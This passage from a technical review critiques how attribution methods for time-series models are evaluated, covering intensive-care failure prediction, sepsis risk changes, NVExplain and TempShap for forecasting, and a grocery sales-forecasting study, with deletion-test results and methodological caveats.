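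The choice of time steps makes a jump more likely. The prediction task covers only patients who are not yet in failure, but all four maps come from periods when the patient was already in failure. The network probably had no training target at those steps, so its output there may be arbitrary.

Even if the model's predictions at the two steps were equal, a change in the attribution map would not show that the map is wrong. If a model outputs the larger of two readings, and these go from 4.0 and 3.9 to 3.9 and 4.0, the output stays at 4.0 while a faithful gradient map moves all its credit from the first reading to the second. A better check would be to overwrite the readings that only one of the two maps highlights and compare the model's response at both steps. GradientSHAP also draws random samples, so running it twice at the same step would show how much of the change in its maps is noise.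 The maps from integrated gradients also changed, although that method has no such randomness.

Yadav and Subbian also object that gradient and SHAP maps assign nearly all the importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. These maps could be accurate. Hospital software often fills gaps by carrying the last measurement forward, and the current step then already holds the latest known value of every variable. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) argue that maps shouldn't credit these copied values, because clinicians want to see real measurements. But if the model uses a copied value, a faithful map has to highlight it.

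The study's best evidence of an error is that the maps from feature ablation, feature permutation and one version of occlusion gave nonzero scores to readings taken after the prediction. If the mask works, these readings cannot affect the prediction and must score exactly zero. For occlusion, the cause may be a window that covers both earlier and later steps and gives them all the same score. Alternatively, the mask may hide later segments but not later steps within the same segment, in which case the maps are right and the model is at fault. Changing only the later readings and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the fault is in the maps or the model.

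### Smoother maps as a remedy

Yadav and Subbian also object that FIT's scores change abruptly from step to step, although intensive-care measurements usually follow smooth trends. But FIT measures how far each new set of readings shifts the prediction, so a sudden shift in the prediction should produce an abrupt change in the scores.

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks, specifically Dynamask and ExtrMask, as a solution. On the same two patients, these gave smoother maps, with scores that rose as the onset of failure approached. Yadav and Subbian judged this by eye and ran no deletion test. The setup of the comparison also favours masks. Dynamask penalises abrupt changes, so its maps are smooth whatever the model does. Both methods were also set to produce one map for the whole stay instead of one for each prediction, so there were no maps from adjacent predictions that could differ.

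Kim and colleagues tested attribution methods numerically on an LSTM that predicts deterioration from MIMIC-III intensive-care data. They deleted 50 cells one after another and summed the changes in output to get the cumulative metrics CPD and CPP, which are multiplied by 1,000 here. They also report the correlation between the sizes of the attribution scores and the changes in output.

| Method | CPD, highest-scored cells (higher is better) | CPP, lowest-scored cells (lower is better) | Correlation |
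|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| ExtrMask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |

Dynamask did worse than integrated gradients on all nine of the study's measures. ExtrMask did better than integrated gradients on four and worse on five. The model and the question differ from those in the HiRID study, but these results are no reason to prefer masks in general.

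For every method except SWING, including the ten not shown in the table, deleting the lowest-scored cells changed the output more than deleting the highest-scored ones. Taken at face value, this result means that reversing those methods' rankings would improve them. A random ranking would help to show whether the maps or the test caused this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Explaining why a prediction changed

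Kim and colleagues explain the change between two predictions instead of each prediction alone. Their example is a sepsis model whose risk estimate rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An attribution map of the last prediction still highlights the inputs that keep the estimate high, but the doctor wants to know what lowered it.

Hardt and colleagues had posed this question in 2019. They adapted integrated gradients by choosing a reference input in which nothing has changed since the doctor's last visit. If a patient's temperature was 98°F then and is 102°F now, the method adds up gradients between those two values, including around the fever threshold, where the model may be most sensitive. A gradient taken only at 102°F could miss that sensitivity. To test the explanations, they asked medical students and an intensive-care doctor how useful they were. They used separate models for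 the alerts and the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for any complete and linear method with a fixed reference, the change in a prediction splits exactly into three parts. In the hourly example, the new reading adds 3.0, the attributions of the readings still in the window fall by 0.8 and 1.5, and the loss of the reading that drops out subtracts 0.2, which together give the observed rise of 0.5. For other methods, subtracting one attribution map from another doesn't generally explain the change, so they apply the method directly to the difference between the two predictions.

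Kim and colleagues' own method, SWING, is a version of integrated gradients with the preceding window as its reference, so each cell starts from the value one step earlier. The deletion test also overwrites cells with earlier values. They had good reason to choose this replacement, since a generative model scored zeros as about nine times as unlike real data as carried-forward values (0.840 against 0.093). But it makes the test and the method perform nearly the same operation, which favours SWING just as regeneration favoured GRAIL.

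### Lags and horizons in forecasts

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) adapted the deletion test to forecasters with two metrics in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. AOPCR is the average change in the forecast as the ten highest-scored cells are deleted one by one. APT is the share of cells that must be deleted before the forecast moves by 10%. They used household electricity data and drugstore sales.

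The two metrics can favour different methods. For an LSTM on the electricity data, SHAP did better on AOPCR than occlusion with average values (0.114 against 0.086) but slightly worse on APT, where lower is better (14.1% against 13.0%). AOPCR tests only the ten top-ranked cells, about 1% of that input. For a simpler network on the sales data, APT was 81.0% for occlusion and 84.2% for random order, so occlusion's maps were barely informative.

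Ozyegen and colleagues calculated both metrics separately for each forecast horizon, because different inputs may matter at different horizons, but published averages across all horizons. A method that explains forecasts for the next hour well and those for the twelfth hour badly can get the same average as one that is mediocre at every horizon.

*NVExplain*, from August 2026, gives every lag a score for every horizon. It slides a window along the series, records the model's internal state for each window and measures how far the state moves from one window to the next. If m(a) is the size of the movement a steps ago, the score for lag j at horizon h is

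S(j, h) = Σ from a = 0 to j − 1 of m(a) · e^(−a/s_h)

The constant s_h, which grows with the horizon, sets how quickly older movements lose weight. A final step rescales the scores to add up to 1 for each horizon.

The paper compares the resulting maps with integrated gradients and TimeSHAP on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecaster, using 128 lags and 72 horizons. A horizon passes the test if replacing the top-ranked lags with averages changes its forecast enough, both in relative terms and compared with replacing random or bottom-ranked lags. NVExplain trailed integrated gradients on the influenza data, but it had the highest pass rate, or tied for it, on the other three datasets:

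| Method | Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain | 99.1% | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 83.8% | 48.5% |
| Random scores | 13.9% | 17.3% | 7.4% |

It was also faster, taking 15 seconds on the weather data where TimeSHAP took 133 and integrated gradients 259.

However, the formula fixes the ranking of the lags in advance. S is a running sum of terms that are never negative, so it can only rise as j increases. If the weighted movements are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the scores are 1, 2.5 and 3. Other movements would change the scores but not their order, whatever the model, the series or the horizon. The printed formula gives the largest j the highest score, but the paper's weather map shows higher scores for recent lags, so the software presumably numbers the lags in the opposite direction. If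 so, the test always replaces the most recent readings, and the high pass rates show that MOMENT's forecasts depend on those readings. A rule that always ranked the latest reading first would then do equally well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Part of the maps' smoothness also comes from the formula. The paper contrasts NVExplain's gradual decay on the weather data with TimeSHAP's fragmented map. But the horizon enters NVExplain's formula only through s_h, which the user chooses, so the map would vary smoothly across horizons even if the model's behaviour differed greatly between neighbouring horizons.

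Some forecasting models do not show this smooth pattern. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, estimated Shapley values for every input cell and horizon on three datasets, each with an LSTM, a transformer and a linear model. For most variables, influence was spread almost evenly over the 24 lags, and recent lags were not consistently more influential. The influence of the top variable rose and fell across the horizon instead of fading. Their scores measure how much each cell reduces the forecast's error, not how much it changes the forecast, so the two sets of maps are not directly comparable. Still, a formula that imposes a steady decay could not have revealed these patterns.

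### Thirty series out of 174,685

A shop that uses a sales forecast to order stock may want to know whether a recent trend or a promotion raised the forecast. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) studies one convolutional network trained on 174,685 series of daily sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The network predicts the next 16 days of sales from 90 days of sales and promotions.

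Kechyn's method starts with every input at a reference value, then switches named groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, to their actual values in a fixed order. Each group's contribution is the resulting change in the forecast. The contributions always add up to the difference between the final forecast and the starting one, but this is true of any grouping in any order, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness.

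The deletion and insertion tests used 30 series drawn at random. Kechyn compared attribution order with random order and averaged the gap between the two curves:

| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation between series | p-value | Range of p over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 to 0.00011 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 to 0.0044 |

Deletion was significant at the 0.001 level and insertion at the 0.01 level on all five seeds. The seeds changed the random sample of reference series that SHAP uses, so this consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on that sample. The five runs used the same products, so they don't test whether the result holds for other products.

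The mention of SHAP also makes it unclear whether Kechyn tested the proposed method. That method scores a few groups, but the tests need a ranking of individual positions. The ranking apparently came from a gradient-based version of SHAP, which Kechyn rejects for explaining groups. If so, the p-values support the SHAP scores but are not evidence about the proposed contributions.

A small p-value shows that the average gap is unlikely to be zero. It doesn't show that the gap is large, because with 3,000 series a mean gap of 0.02 with the same spread would also give p below 0.001. It also doesn't show that attribution order beats random order for a particular product. If the gaps followed a normal distribution with the published mean and spread, attribution order would do worse than random order on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn accepts that the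 result holds for the population of series and not for each one.

Random order is also easy to beat. If a product sells on only a few days and the reference value is close to zero, deleting a day without sales changes almost nothing. A ranking by sales volume would therefore beat random order on most models without any information about how the model works. Ranking the most recent days first might also beat it. A test against these simple orders would show whether the attributions add anything.

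Another weakness of the group contributions, which Kechyn acknowledges, is that they change with the order and the reference input. Order mattered in the same way for steps 3 and 4 of the four-step function in the first section. A manager could therefore see a different contribution from the same promotion after someone changes the software's settings.

Promotions seemed to matter for only a minority of products. For 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days, Kechyn divided the average size of the scores on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, and only about 20% of series had a ratio above 2. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the model ignores promotions. If the input is 1 on promotion days and 0 otherwise, and the reference value is 0.5, a linear model's scores are the same size on both kinds of day, however much it relies on promotions. Training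 the network without the promotion data gave better evidence that promotions mattered little, because its error rose only from 0.6102 to 0.6137.

### Real redundancy without known answers

These studies test the kinds of models that hospitals and shops might use, on data with more redundancy than most synthetic series. Zheng and colleagues found that their forecaster was accurate with only 14% to 20% of the observations. With this much redundancy, deleting one cell at a time understates what a group of cells contributes. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect with two noisy copies of the same signal. Single-deletion scores credited the pair with about half of its joint value, while Shapley values credited it with roughly the full amount.

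On the real datasets, the Shapley rankings also beat rankings from single deletions in 26 of 27 runs of a deletion test that replaced deleted cells with average values. The advantage disappeared when the test instead used values predicted from the remaining cells. The correct rankings for these datasets are unknown, so neither result is grounds for rejecting the other.

When a forecaster is linear, its Shapley values can be calculated directly from its coefficients, so estimates can be checked against them even on real data. Zhao and colleagues' estimates matched these values on all three datasets. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show how well the scores describe a network in which inputs interact.

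Even large differences between models' attribution maps can be hard to interpret. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) explained three models that update a breast-cancer patient's expected survival as new blood tests arrive. The models were about equally accurate, but according to their maps, one relied mainly on recent tests, another on both early and recent tests, and the third about equally on all periods. All three maps may be right, because models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Nguyen and Guilloux warn that when a model predicts poorly, it is unclear whether an odd map comes from the model or from the explanation.

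The evidence is also narrow. The critical-care study examines two patients from one database, the sales study uses data from one retailer, and NVExplain uses four datasets but only one forecaster. Running the same methods and controls on several models and datasets would show which of these results depend on the model or dataset.
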